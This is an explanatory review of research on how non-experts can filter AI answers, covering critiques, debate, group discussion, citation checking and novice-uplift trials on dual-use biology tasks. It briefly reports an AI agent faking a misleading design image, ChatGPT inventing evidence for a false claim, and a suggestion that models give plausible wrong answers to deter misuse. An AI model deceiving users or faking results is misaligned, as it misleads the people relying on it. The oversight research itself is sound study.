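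An example shows how much that skill matters. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 quiz questions right. A critic objects to 14 of the 20 wrong answers and 24 of the 80 right ones, so most of its objections are false alarms. The table compares the results of different ways a novice could handle the objections.

| How the novice treats the objections | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Coverage | Precision |
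|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them all | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Rejects every answer the critic objects to | 56 | 6 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Checks each objection and judges 80% of them correctly | 75 | 9 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Tosses a coin over each objection | 68 | 13 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

A novice who cannot judge the objections can still raise precision to 90% by rejecting every answer that draws one, but this lowers coverage because it also rejects 24 right answers. Someone able to check the objections could keep most of those right answers without lowering precision much. As models improve, false alarms make up a larger share of a critic's objections. If the model were right 95% of the time and the critic had the same two rates, only about one objection in nine would concern a wrong answer.

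This example assumes that the critic catches 70% of the errors. It may catch far fewer if it shares the misconceptions of the model it reviews, which often happens even when the models come from different companies. For example, a critic that relies on the same outdated list of moons will accept "Jupiter" as the answer.

A critic can also miss an error because it cannot see the evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and videos, at least as well as a paid professional. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, still matched or beat the professionals on only 15.8% of projects. The figures do not show how much the review contributed.

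The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, described one faked result from the same test, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced a misleading picture of a three-dimensional design. A critic could detect this only by opening the design file and inspecting the shapes in it. A novice who asks for a critique should therefore give the critic the underlying files or documents as well as the answer.

### Two models argue before a human judge

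A single critic may be wrong, and the novice may not notice. In a debate, two models defend different answers, and each tries to expose weaknesses in the other's case. This is meant to make a false claim harder to maintain, because an equally able opponent has a reason to attack it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test with human judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Each debater wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds and could quote the story. A program marked quotations as verified if they matched the text exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

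The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21 after training and a trial period, selecting them for consistency and clear explanations. For comparison, some judges questioned a single model, called a consultant, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. The researchers ran the same tests with language models as judges.

| What the judge saw | People | Model judges |
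|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| The same, with one consultant | 78% | 54% |
| The same, with two debaters | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | 89% | 93% |

The 89% comes from an earlier study that used a wider set of questions, and people with the story would probably have done better on the questions Khan and colleagues selected. If 89% is the right comparison, debate closed 97% of the gap between judges without the story and readers who had it. If those readers would have answered every question correctly, debate closed 70%. Either figure is impressive, but the judges lacked the story rather than training, so they could understand the key passage once a debater quoted it.

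Judges also had a fairly good idea of when they were right. In Khan and colleagues' study, keeping only the judgements made with at least 75% confidence left 65% of them and raised the share that were correct to 94%. By calculation, this filter accepted about 69% of the judges' right choices and 33% of their wrong ones. People who read a model's answers without debate or other aids were typically worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the tests differ too much for a close comparison.

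Judges who chose wrongly in a debate usually did so because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations, while those who went wrong with a consultant had usually failed to draw out the quotations that would have exposed the consultant. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy, which surprised the researchers. This is convenient for a novice, who can read a finished debate without having to know what to ask.

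Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This made model judges more accurate when they heard a debate but less accurate when they heard a consultant, so persuasive skill seems to be most dangerous when nobody argues the other side.

People with relevant training can also defer to a single adviser. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, reported a trial in October 2026 in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent on a statistical problem. At each of four decisions, the researchers tossed a coin to choose which of two reasonable options the agent would favour, and the agent made an honest case for it. The analysts, who did not know about the coin toss, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, and 77% of them repeated its arguments when they later explained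 their choices. Both options were defensible, so the trial measured how much people defer to a one-sided case, not how often they accept errors.

Other experiments give weaker support to debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, report that earlier researchers tried debates of one or two rounds between people and found no significant benefit to the judges. A later study found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were versions of GPT-4.

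Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested debate on nine sets of questions, including maths, logic, science and questions about images. Their judges were language models, mostly weaker than the debaters. On every set, judges did better with a debate than with a consultant. But compared with judges answering alone, debate clearly helped only where the debaters had an article the judge could not see. On the other questions it helped a little or not at all. Judges who could read the article themselves did better than judges who saw a debate about it.

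These results suggest that much of the benefit Khan and colleagues found came from passing on verified evidence. They warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. For a novice, a debate about what a tenancy agreement says is therefore more promising than one about a difficult physics calculation. The novice can search the agreement for each quoted sentence, but has no similar way to check a step in the calculation.

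Results from model judges may not carry over to people. A weak language model has broad knowledge and may do well on a science question without help, while a person with no science training would be close to guessing and would have more to gain from help. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly. They call for comparisons with human judges.

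In another part of the experiment, models chose which answer to defend, as an ordinary chatbot does. The judges found a consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In a debate, they followed the model's choice a little less often when it was right and much less often when it was wrong. Opposition therefore helped the judges filter out wrong answers, although they also rejected slightly more correct ones. The two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' exam experiment had a similar advantage over one-sided ones.

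A novice can set up a small debate by taking two conflicting answers and asking a different model to defend each one with quotations from a named document. One of the two answers was always right in these experiments, but outside an experiment both may be wrong, and the debate will still produce a winner.

### Several models revise after reading each other

In a group discussion, models answer separately, read each other's answers, and revise their own over one or more rounds. Researchers often call this multi-agent debate too, although no model has to defend a particular side. The novice usually receives only the group's final answer, so this arrangement requires the least effort from them.

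Groups of models that criticise each other's answers score higher than a single reply, but so does a simple vote among separate replies. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separates the rounds of discussion from the majority vote that typically follows them. The discussion is worth having only if it makes the final vote more accurate than a vote on the first answers, which means it must correct wrong majorities more often than it overturns right ones.

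Huang and colleagues had already compared discussion with voting, with the same number of replies for each. Three copies of GPT-3.5 answered grade-school maths problems and discussed them for two rounds. A single reply was right 76.7% of the time.

| Total replies | Vote among separate replies | Discussion among three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

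One round of discussion scored slightly higher than a vote on three replies, but a second round added nothing. A vote on six or nine separate replies scored higher than a discussion that used as many. Huang and colleagues conclude that discussion is another way to find the most consistent answer, with the models choosing it instead of a vote count. The test used copies of one old model, so a mix of different models might gain more from reading each other's answers.

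A likely reason for the poor result is that models are no longer independent once they have read each other's answers. Suppose two models wrongly answer Jupiter to the question about moons and a third correctly answers Saturn. Before any discussion, the novice sees a two-to-one split and has a reason to look the answer up. If the third model then switches to Jupiter, the wrong answer still wins the vote, but it now looks safer because all three models agree.

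Some systems also remove signs of disagreement. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), which tests ways for a group of models to reach a decision, instructs a model to extract the final solution from each reply and delete any statements of agreement or disagreement. This makes the answers easier to count, but a novice who sees only the output loses the best clue that an answer is uncertain. Users of such a system can check for disagreement by asking to see the models' first answers and which of them changed.

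### When a critique beats a second opinion

A person with a few minutes can ask for a critique or for another answer. If the question has a short answer, asking for another is usually better. Separate replies are easy to compare, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that voting on them works at least as well as discussion and avoids the damage that self-review can do. Similarly, Saunders and colleagues found that revising a summary with the best of several critiques did about as well as writing eight new summaries and keeping the one that a model rated best.

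Critiques have a clearer advantage when the answer is long and has no single result to compare. Two programs or essays may differ in many harmless ways, so a novice learns little about the faults in one by comparing it with another.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT's critiques with a second human rating on general chatbot answers, most of which contained no code. CriticGPT reviewed answers that one human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, another person checked the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers that the first had called flawless.

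The 24% covers only the answers CriticGPT objected to, while the 6% covers all those the first rater had passed. With the critic, people found four times as many serious problems per answer they reread. To find more in total, CriticGPT would have had to object to over a quarter of all the answers. Some of the agreement may also have come from people accepting convincing but mistaken objections.

A person can get both a second opinion and a critique if the second model answers before it sees the first model's reply. The son with the medication schedule could ask two models separately for a schedule and find that they differ about one pair of tablets. He could then show each model the other's version and ask what is wrong with it and where the rule about those tablets is written down. If one model cites the leaflet that comes with the tablets, he can read the rule there himself.

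## Checking answers against published sources

Looking up a claim in a published source can expose errors that remain after repeated questions, comparison and critique. A second model may repeat the first one's mistake, but the leaflet that comes with a medicine does not depend on what either model learned. Looking a claim up usually takes more effort than the other checks, and a novice can do some parts of it much better than others.

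### The steps of a lookup

Suppose a chatbot tells the son that his mother should take her thyroid tablet on an empty stomach, at least four hours apart from her calcium tablet, and gives a link. Checking this takes five steps:

| Step | In the example | Can a novice do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | "Empty stomach" and "four hours from calcium" | Usually, and a model can help |
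| Find a source for each claim | The leaflet for the thyroid tablet | Yes, if the answer names a good source; otherwise it takes some knowledge to pick search terms and judge sources |
| Confirm that the source exists | Open the link | Yes |
| Decide whether the source supports the claim | Read what the leaflet has on calcium | Usually for a single fact, less often for a summary of several pages |
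| Decide whether it applies to the case | Consider her four other medicines and her general health | Often not, without knowledge of the field |

The last three steps match three questions in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A list of citations often shows only that the sources exist. Whether a source is adequate depends on factors such as how the study was done, how old it is and whom it covered. Doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* looked at the methods and reliability of the sources an AI cited, but they also relied on their own knowledge and gut feeling. The son has neither, but he can ring a pharmacist about the last step once he has done the others.

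Splitting the answer into claims matters because a sentence can contain both true and false ones. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* checks medical answers claim by claim because systems that retrieve documents before answering can still make false statements, and their citations are often inaccurate. But a claim taken out of context may lose a condition that made it true, such as "in adults", so it is safer to check each claim with the full answer in view. It is also safer to accept a sentence only if every part of it passes.

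### How often the citations hold up

Many chatbots now search the web and link to sources in their answers, so a novice doesn't have to find them. Some of the links don't work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the web addresses that ten models gave in reply to research questions (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, 2026). Depending on the model, 5% to 18% did not open. They then looked for the missing pages in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Between 3% and 13% of all the addresses had no archived copy and had probably never existed, although the archive doesn't save every page.

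The failure rate also varied by subject. In a second test across 32 fields, 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's mathematics links failed, compared with 17% of its healthcare and medicine links.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests links and let them correct their own citations. The share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three, although the program could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked it. A novice can run the same test by clicking each link.

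Much more often, a link opens a real page on the right subject, but the page does not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them research questions and write reports with citations. A language model then compared each claim with the page cited for it. The table shows four of the 14 models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the right subject | Page supports the claim |
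|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Nearly every citation leads to a respectable page on the right topic, so a novice who confirms only that much learns very little. The useful part of the check is finding the sentence that supports the claim.

The figures in the last column may be too low. The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the page left it uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage also counted for all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the model had not meant it to cover. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. Newer models have come out since and may cite more accurately.

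More searching made the citations worse. When GPT-5.4 could use its search tools at most twice, the cited pages supported 79% of its claims. With a limit of 150 uses, they supported 17%. Support for Claude Opus 4.6's claims fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, in which the model mixes up facts from different pages as they accumulate. Another possibility is that longer research produces broader claims that draw on several pages, so no single page supports them. Either way, people who ask for a more thorough report have more checking to do.

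These failures add up over a whole answer. In an earlier test, reported in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) put 800 common medical questions to seven models. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the answers, and sometimes contradicted them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported. Doctors who independently assessed the citations supported these findings.

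Judging by the two GPT-4o figures, unsupported statements seem to cluster in particular answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, an answer with four statements would be fully supported only 24% of the time, but slightly more than half of the answers were fully supported. A novice who finds one unsupported statement therefore has some reason to distrust the rest of that answer.

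An unsupported claim may still be true, so this filter can remove true claims as well as false ones. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, 80 of them true, and the cited pages support 60 of the true claims and four of the false ones. Keeping only supported claims raises precision from 80% to 94%, but coverage drops to 64% and the novice loses 20 true claims. Searching for better sources would recover some of them but take more time.

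### Source passages compared with AI explanations

Few people will read a whole page for every claim. They can save time by reading only the relevant passages, or by asking an AI system to explain whether the evidence supports the claim. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these two methods. The researchers gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers.

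One group saw only the claims. A second saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had picked for each claim. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, based on the same paragraphs. A fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, and a fifth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation.

People judged 59% of claims correctly with no help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so a person who copied every verdict would probably have done slightly better than those who read the explanations and judged the claims themselves.

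When ChatGPT was wrong, however, people who read its explanation judged only 35% of claims correctly, worse than tossing a coin, while people who read the paragraphs judged 54% correctly. Many participants wrote that the explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it. When ChatGPT was asked to argue for the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it stated that he was third "according to the evidence from Wikipedia". When asked to argue against the same claim, it correctly ranked him fifth.

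Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI system had extracted from three articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had planted errors in about 30% of the answers. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third had an AI explanation.

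The table expresses the results of both experiments as the two filter rates. For the first experiment, the rates are how often people's verdicts matched ChatGPT's when ChatGPT was right and when it was wrong, whether or not people had seen its verdicts. For the second, the rates are calculated from overall accuracy and the share of answers people accepted.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted (*t*) | Wrong answers accepted (*f*) | *t* ÷ *f* | Time per answer |
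|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims: no help | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1.2 | – |
| Wikipedia claims: ten paragraphs | 0.79 | 0.46 | 1.7 | 2.5 min |
| Wikipedia claims: AI explanation | 0.87 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.0 min |
| Wikipedia claims: AI arguments on both sides | 0.73 | 0.44 | 1.7 | – |
| Wikipedia claims: paragraphs and explanation | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.5 | 2.7 min |
| Wildlife articles: full article | 0.91 | 0.26 | 3.5 | 46 sec |
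| Wildlife articles: three paragraphs | 0.84 | 0.19 | 4.4 | 33 sec |
| Wildlife articles: AI explanation | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 25 sec |

In both experiments, people who read an AI explanation accepted most of the wrong answers. In the wildlife experiment, they also accepted nearly every right answer, so overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. But similar overall accuracy is little help to someone who is checking to catch errors. If 70% of all answers were right, these acceptance rates would mean that 91% of the answers accepted by people with the three paragraphs were right, compared with only 79% for people with the explanation.

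The explanations in the wildlife experiment were deliberately one-sided. Irons and colleagues asked the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check it. In a few cases the model pointed out the error anyway. A more neutral request would probably have done less harm, and in the first experiment arguments for both sides worked about as well as the paragraphs.

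Adding an explanation to the paragraphs did not help people catch ChatGPT's errors. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who had both judged 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who had only the paragraphs. Those with both spent as long on each claim as the other group, so they had not simply skipped the reading.

The paragraphs worked much better on the wildlife articles than on the Wikipedia claims, for at least two reasons. Everything needed to check a wildlife answer was in one known article, and the planted errors were often plain once a reader found the right place, such as Canada given as the location of a study done in Scotland. The Wikipedia claims needed evidence from at least two sentences, and for 18.5% of them the search program missed part of it. Si and colleagues found that both people and ChatGPT were less accurate when evidence was missing.

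Missing context is also a danger for longer answers. When the wildlife answer was a list or a summary instead of a single fact, people given the full article were more accurate than those given the explanation, and apparently somewhat more accurate than those given three paragraphs. A novice can reasonably check a date against one passage but should read more of the source before accepting a summary of it.

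A practical compromise is to rely on verified quotations, as the judges did in Khan and colleagues' debates. The novice asks the model for an exact quotation, searches the page for it, and judges whether the passage supports the claim.

### How far searching can take a person

The experiments with passages used questions that a few paragraphs could answer. GPQA ("Google-proof" question and answer), the science test used in several of the voting experiments, was an attempt to write questions that nobody could answer that way. David Rein and colleagues published it in 2023.

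*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises a test in which specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered them, as did highly skilled people from outside it. The outsiders could use the whole web and had more than half an hour per question on average.

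The experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. The outsiders scored 34%, when guessing would give 25%. If the outsiders guessed at random whenever they couldn't work out an answer, they worked out only about 12% of the answers with half an hour of searching. The same calculation gives 53% for the experts.

GPQA measures an extreme case, because its question writers tried to write questions that a web search wouldn't answer. The non-experts also had to find an answer, whereas someone checking a chatbot starts with a proposed answer and perhaps a source. For both reasons, the 12% figure is not a general estimate of how much novices gain from looking things up. Still, GPQA shows that general ability and free access to the web can't replace training on some questions, even when the answer is one of four listed options.

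GPQA Diamond, the harder part of the test, exaggerates the gap between experts and outsiders. It contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong, a selection that guarantees a large gap. The scores for the full set therefore do not apply to Diamond, although Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* quotes them alongside it.

All these scores come from people. GPT-4 got 39% on Diamond when the test came out, and Artificial Analysis now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have reached their ceiling, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page. On questions like these, a novice who overruled such a model whenever their own search pointed elsewhere would replace many right answers with wrong ones. It is better to search for clear evidence against the model's answer, and to keep the answer if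 the search is merely confusing.

Experts also struggle to check claims from long research reports. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited doctoral-level specialists to check AI-written reports on questions the specialists had proposed, in areas where they had published. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the rest. Four in five of these contained a planted error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification.

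The specialists correctly judged 60.8% of the hidden claims. Most of those claims were faulty, so the specialists caught somewhere between half and three quarters of the planted errors, depending on how well they did on the sound claims. They were working in their own fields and knew that the batches contained hidden tests that affected their pay. The task was difficult partly because checking a single claim can take hours and a report may contain hundreds.

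The researchers then let AI agents dispute the specialists' verdicts. An agent that disagreed had to submit evidence, and the specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. As with critiques, people seem to be much better at judging a specific objection backed by evidence than at searching for errors unprompted. The trial did not include novices, who would be less able to tell which side had the better evidence.

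The agent that Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues built for this work goes through much the same steps as a careful reader:

1. Read the whole report to see what the claim means in context.
2. Run several searches and summarise the documents they return.
3. Ask each document follow-up questions about details that the summary left out.
4. Search again if the evidence is too thin, or else give a verdict with reasons.

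The agent was 27.5 percentage points more accurate on their test than SAFE, an older fact-checking program that matches simple claims to snippets of search results. A novice with such an agent could hand over most of the work but would then have to decide whether to believe the agent, and reading its explanation would be a poor way to decide.

### Answers that no source settles

Checking against sources works only if somebody has published the relevant fact, and several kinds of useful answer are hard to find in print.

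Practical know-how can be difficult to check against published sources because people pass it on by demonstration. A baker knows how dough should feel before it goes into the oven, and a recipe's instruction to knead "until smooth and elastic" conveys only part of that. If a chatbot describes the feel in more detail, a novice may find no page that confirms or contradicts it. Failing to find a source is hard to interpret because the claim might be false, it might be true but unpublished, or the novice might have used the wrong search terms.

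Checking sources can also miss problems with a new combination of known steps. Suppose a chatbot adapts a cake recipe by replacing the eggs with ground flaxseed, the wheat flour with almond flour and the sugar with a sweetener. A novice may find a good source for each replacement on its own, but none of those sources shows that the cake will hold together with all three, since eggs and wheat flour both help to bind it. The novice can find out by spending an afternoon baking it, but many projects can't be tested so easily.

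Research reports contain many claims of this kind. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that checking each claim against its citation misses statements that a model has put together from several documents without citing any of them. This method also fails to distinguish between claims "supported by a text" and those "supported by scientific consensus". A cited paper may be real, relevant and clear, but out of date or part of a disputed minority. Recognizing this usually takes some familiarity with the rest of the literature.

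The third kind is advice for one person. A leaflet can confirm the interval between two tablets, but its guidance is general, and the mother's kidneys or other prescriptions may change the advice. A novice may not know which of the mother's circumstances matter, so may not think to look them up.

Models may also be less accurate where sources are weak. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* cites a test in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, answered 80% of questions about blood-pressure guidelines correctly, but only 36% where the evidence behind the guidelines was weaker. Current models would do better on both. If some difference remains, though, published sources help novices least on the questions where the model makes the most mistakes.

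Checking published sources can remove many errors about published facts, and people in the internet-only groups of uplift trials can already look up those facts without AI. Checking removes far fewer errors in judgement, technique or the fit between one step and the next, so the argument that novices cannot filter answers is most plausible for these errors.

### When AI selects or writes the sources

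Looking up a claim is a strong check because the source is independent of the model, but it is less independent when the model chooses it. Suppose that, of ten web pages on which planet has the most moons, eight list Saturn and two outdated ones list Jupiter. A chatbot that answers Jupiter will tend to cite one of the outdated pages. The novice opens the link, finds a real page that supports the claim, and accepts the wrong answer. A separate, neutrally worded search would probably have turned up Saturn.

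Chatbots differ in how well they choose sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims about five topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited unreliable ones more often. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that web search made OpenAI's models moderately better at judging claims, but Google's models often failed to find useful pages. Giving the models evidence that people had selected helped far more.

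A novice can copy that arrangement by choosing the source before asking the question. If the son photographs the leaflet and asks for its guidance on calcium, the model can still misread the leaflet, but it cannot replace it with a page that supports its answer. This works when the novice knows which source is authoritative, such as a medicine's leaflet or a government page on tax. In an unfamiliar science, knowing which textbook or journal to trust already requires some expertise.

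Web pages may also contain text that a model wrote. If a website publishes a chatbot's mistaken list of moons, another chatbot can find the page and cite it, and the novice will count one error as two pieces of evidence. Shared errors also limit comparisons between models, but here the error appears to come from an outside source. Several pages that copy one another have the same problem, whether a person or a program did the copying.

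Some pages are deliberate fabrications. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) studies how misleading documents can lead research agents to false conclusions. It used an AI judge to decide whether documents were real or fabricated, and most of the judge's instructions would suit a novice. The judge had to search for the specific numbers, dates and named studies in a document, check the institution or publisher behind it, and distrust addresses that merely looked plausible. It also had to avoid calling a claim false just because the claim was unfamiliar.

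Tracing a claim back to a named study, law or official record is the best way to tell whether several pages are independent. Older pages can also help, because a page that the Wayback Machine saved before chatbots became common in late 2022 is unlikely to contain chatbot errors. However, it is more likely to be out of date on a subject that changes, such as the number of known moons.

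## Trials of novices with AI on written and computer tasks

In the experiments on reading, critiques and lookups, researchers decided what help people would get, such as a debate or three paragraphs from an article. Someone using a chatbot at home has to decide whether and how to check its answers. In several trials, researchers gave novices AI and a hard task, let them work as they liked, and scored the results. The scores reflect how well people check answers, but also everything else they do with a model, including how they word their questions.

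### An early trial with an unreliable model

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used a design called sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The researchers choose a task that the model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants then try to get good answers from the model without expert help.

One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a test that covers high-school to professional level. The other group had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. All questions had four options. The assistant was an Anthropic chat model that is very weak by current standards, and the instructions warned people that it would get fewer than three quarters of the story questions right on its own.

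| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, without web search | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |

People with the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone, using checks they mostly worked out for themselves. They restarted the conversation about twice per exam question, because the model tended to defend its earlier mistakes. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and looked for inconsistencies. They also learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. For the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text for them.

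They were much worse at knowing when they had succeeded. The weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and 81% of those answers were right. Accepting only those answers would have kept about 87% of the right answers and 73% of the wrong ones. Bowman and colleagues also saw people accept false claims that sounded plausible.

The trial was small, with four people left in each group after the researchers removed one of the original five, who had scored higher alone than the model did. The conditions favoured the participants, who saw the correct answer after every question and so could learn which tactics worked. This feedback may not have helped much, since average accuracy rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

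### Biology questions with several models

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran a much larger study with leading models of 2025. "Dual-use" knowledge can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, and "in silico" means that all the work was on a computer. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, though some had worked on testing language models. They were in two groups:

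- Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered multiple-choice and short written questions over two months. Each person alternated between having AI and having only the internet, so the researchers could compare people with themselves.
- Forty-seven people with scientific or technical backgrounds, who could program, did longer coding and design exercises. Each usually did one exercise, either with AI or without it.

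The tasks came from eight sets. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for many of the multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the longest exercise. Every 30 minutes, people recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it. Those with AI could use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as much as they liked. They could also use Google's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, up to once an hour.

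After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. The study reports an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and wrongly describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which roughly quadrupled from 1 right answer for every 19 wrong ones to 1 for about every 5. Accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high. The difference matters more when accuracy without AI is higher, since the same odds ratio would raise 50% only to 81%.

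Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight task sets. On the other, the 13-hour exercise, people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone had received the key research paper for that exercise, so AI had less to add. The table gives unadjusted scores, which are higher than the adjusted estimates, for five of the other sets.

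| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Models alone | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | – | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | 60.5% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | 10.7% | – |

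The novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half, on the three tests for which the table lists both time limits. The experts also worked without AI and were not asked to judge the models' answers, so the comparison does not measure the discernment gap.

The AI Security Institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a laboratory procedure with AI as with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

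### What the novices did to check

After each task, participants wrote about how they had worked, and a language model sorted their comments into categories. Of those with AI, 83.1% mentioned checking a model's output at least once over two months. The category includes anyone who reported cross-checking, whether or not the check was any good. The percentages match whole numbers out of 77 (64 of 77 is 83.1%), but the study had only 57 participants, so the researchers may have counted some people more than once.

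About half (51.9%) expressed uncertainty about which model to believe. In one case, Claude called a step acceptable and Gemini explained why it could cause a problem. The participant took the disagreement as a reason not to rely on a single model and did outside research to settle it. Another participant, working on a different question, reported not feeling stuck because the models "generally outputted similar answers". Both used agreement between models as a filter, but the second participant could not tell whether the models shared an error.

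People were also far too confident. AI made them more confident, though also more accurate at a given level of confidence. When people with AI said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with roughly 35% for those without it. Novices with AI got about a third of the questions right across the five sets in the table, so complete confidence seems to have been only a modest sign of a better answer.

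Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model might deter misuse better by giving plausible but wrong answers than by refusing, because a refusal prompts the user to look elsewhere. Scale Labs, the research group behind the study, repeats the suggestion in its summary, but the study did not test it. The tactic would work only if novices failed to notice the wrong answers, and many of these participants could compare a deliberately wrong answer with a correct one from another company's model.

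### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The models alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored about half as high as the models alone, even though the novices had far more time and could search the web.

Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance (a high *f*) and rejecting right advice under-reliance (a low *t*). Either could describe these novices, but they affect the score differently. Someone who copies every answer from one model gets that model's score, so over-reliance on a single model can stop a person from doing better than the model but cannot make them do worse. Anyone who scored lower than the model must have lost some right answers at some point.

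Zhang and colleagues suggest that under-reliance is part of the explanation. They found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Steyvers and colleagues had found that people who overruled a model's multiple-choice answer were right less often than the model was on the same questions. But the link between deferring and scoring higher could also arise because people defer more when the models agree and the explanation is clear, which is also when the question is likely to be easy.

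The other reading is that the novices filtered badly. When several models are available, one might give the right answer and another a wrong one, and a person who cannot judge between them may pick the wrong one. For example, if one chatbot answers Saturn to the question about moons and a second answers Jupiter, a user who finds the second more convincing over-relies on it and under-relies on the first.

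Some people may never have seen the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most popular model, but it handled only about a third of the messages, so many replies came from models that may have been weaker on the question. People may also have asked about only part of a question, while the researchers gave the models the full question.

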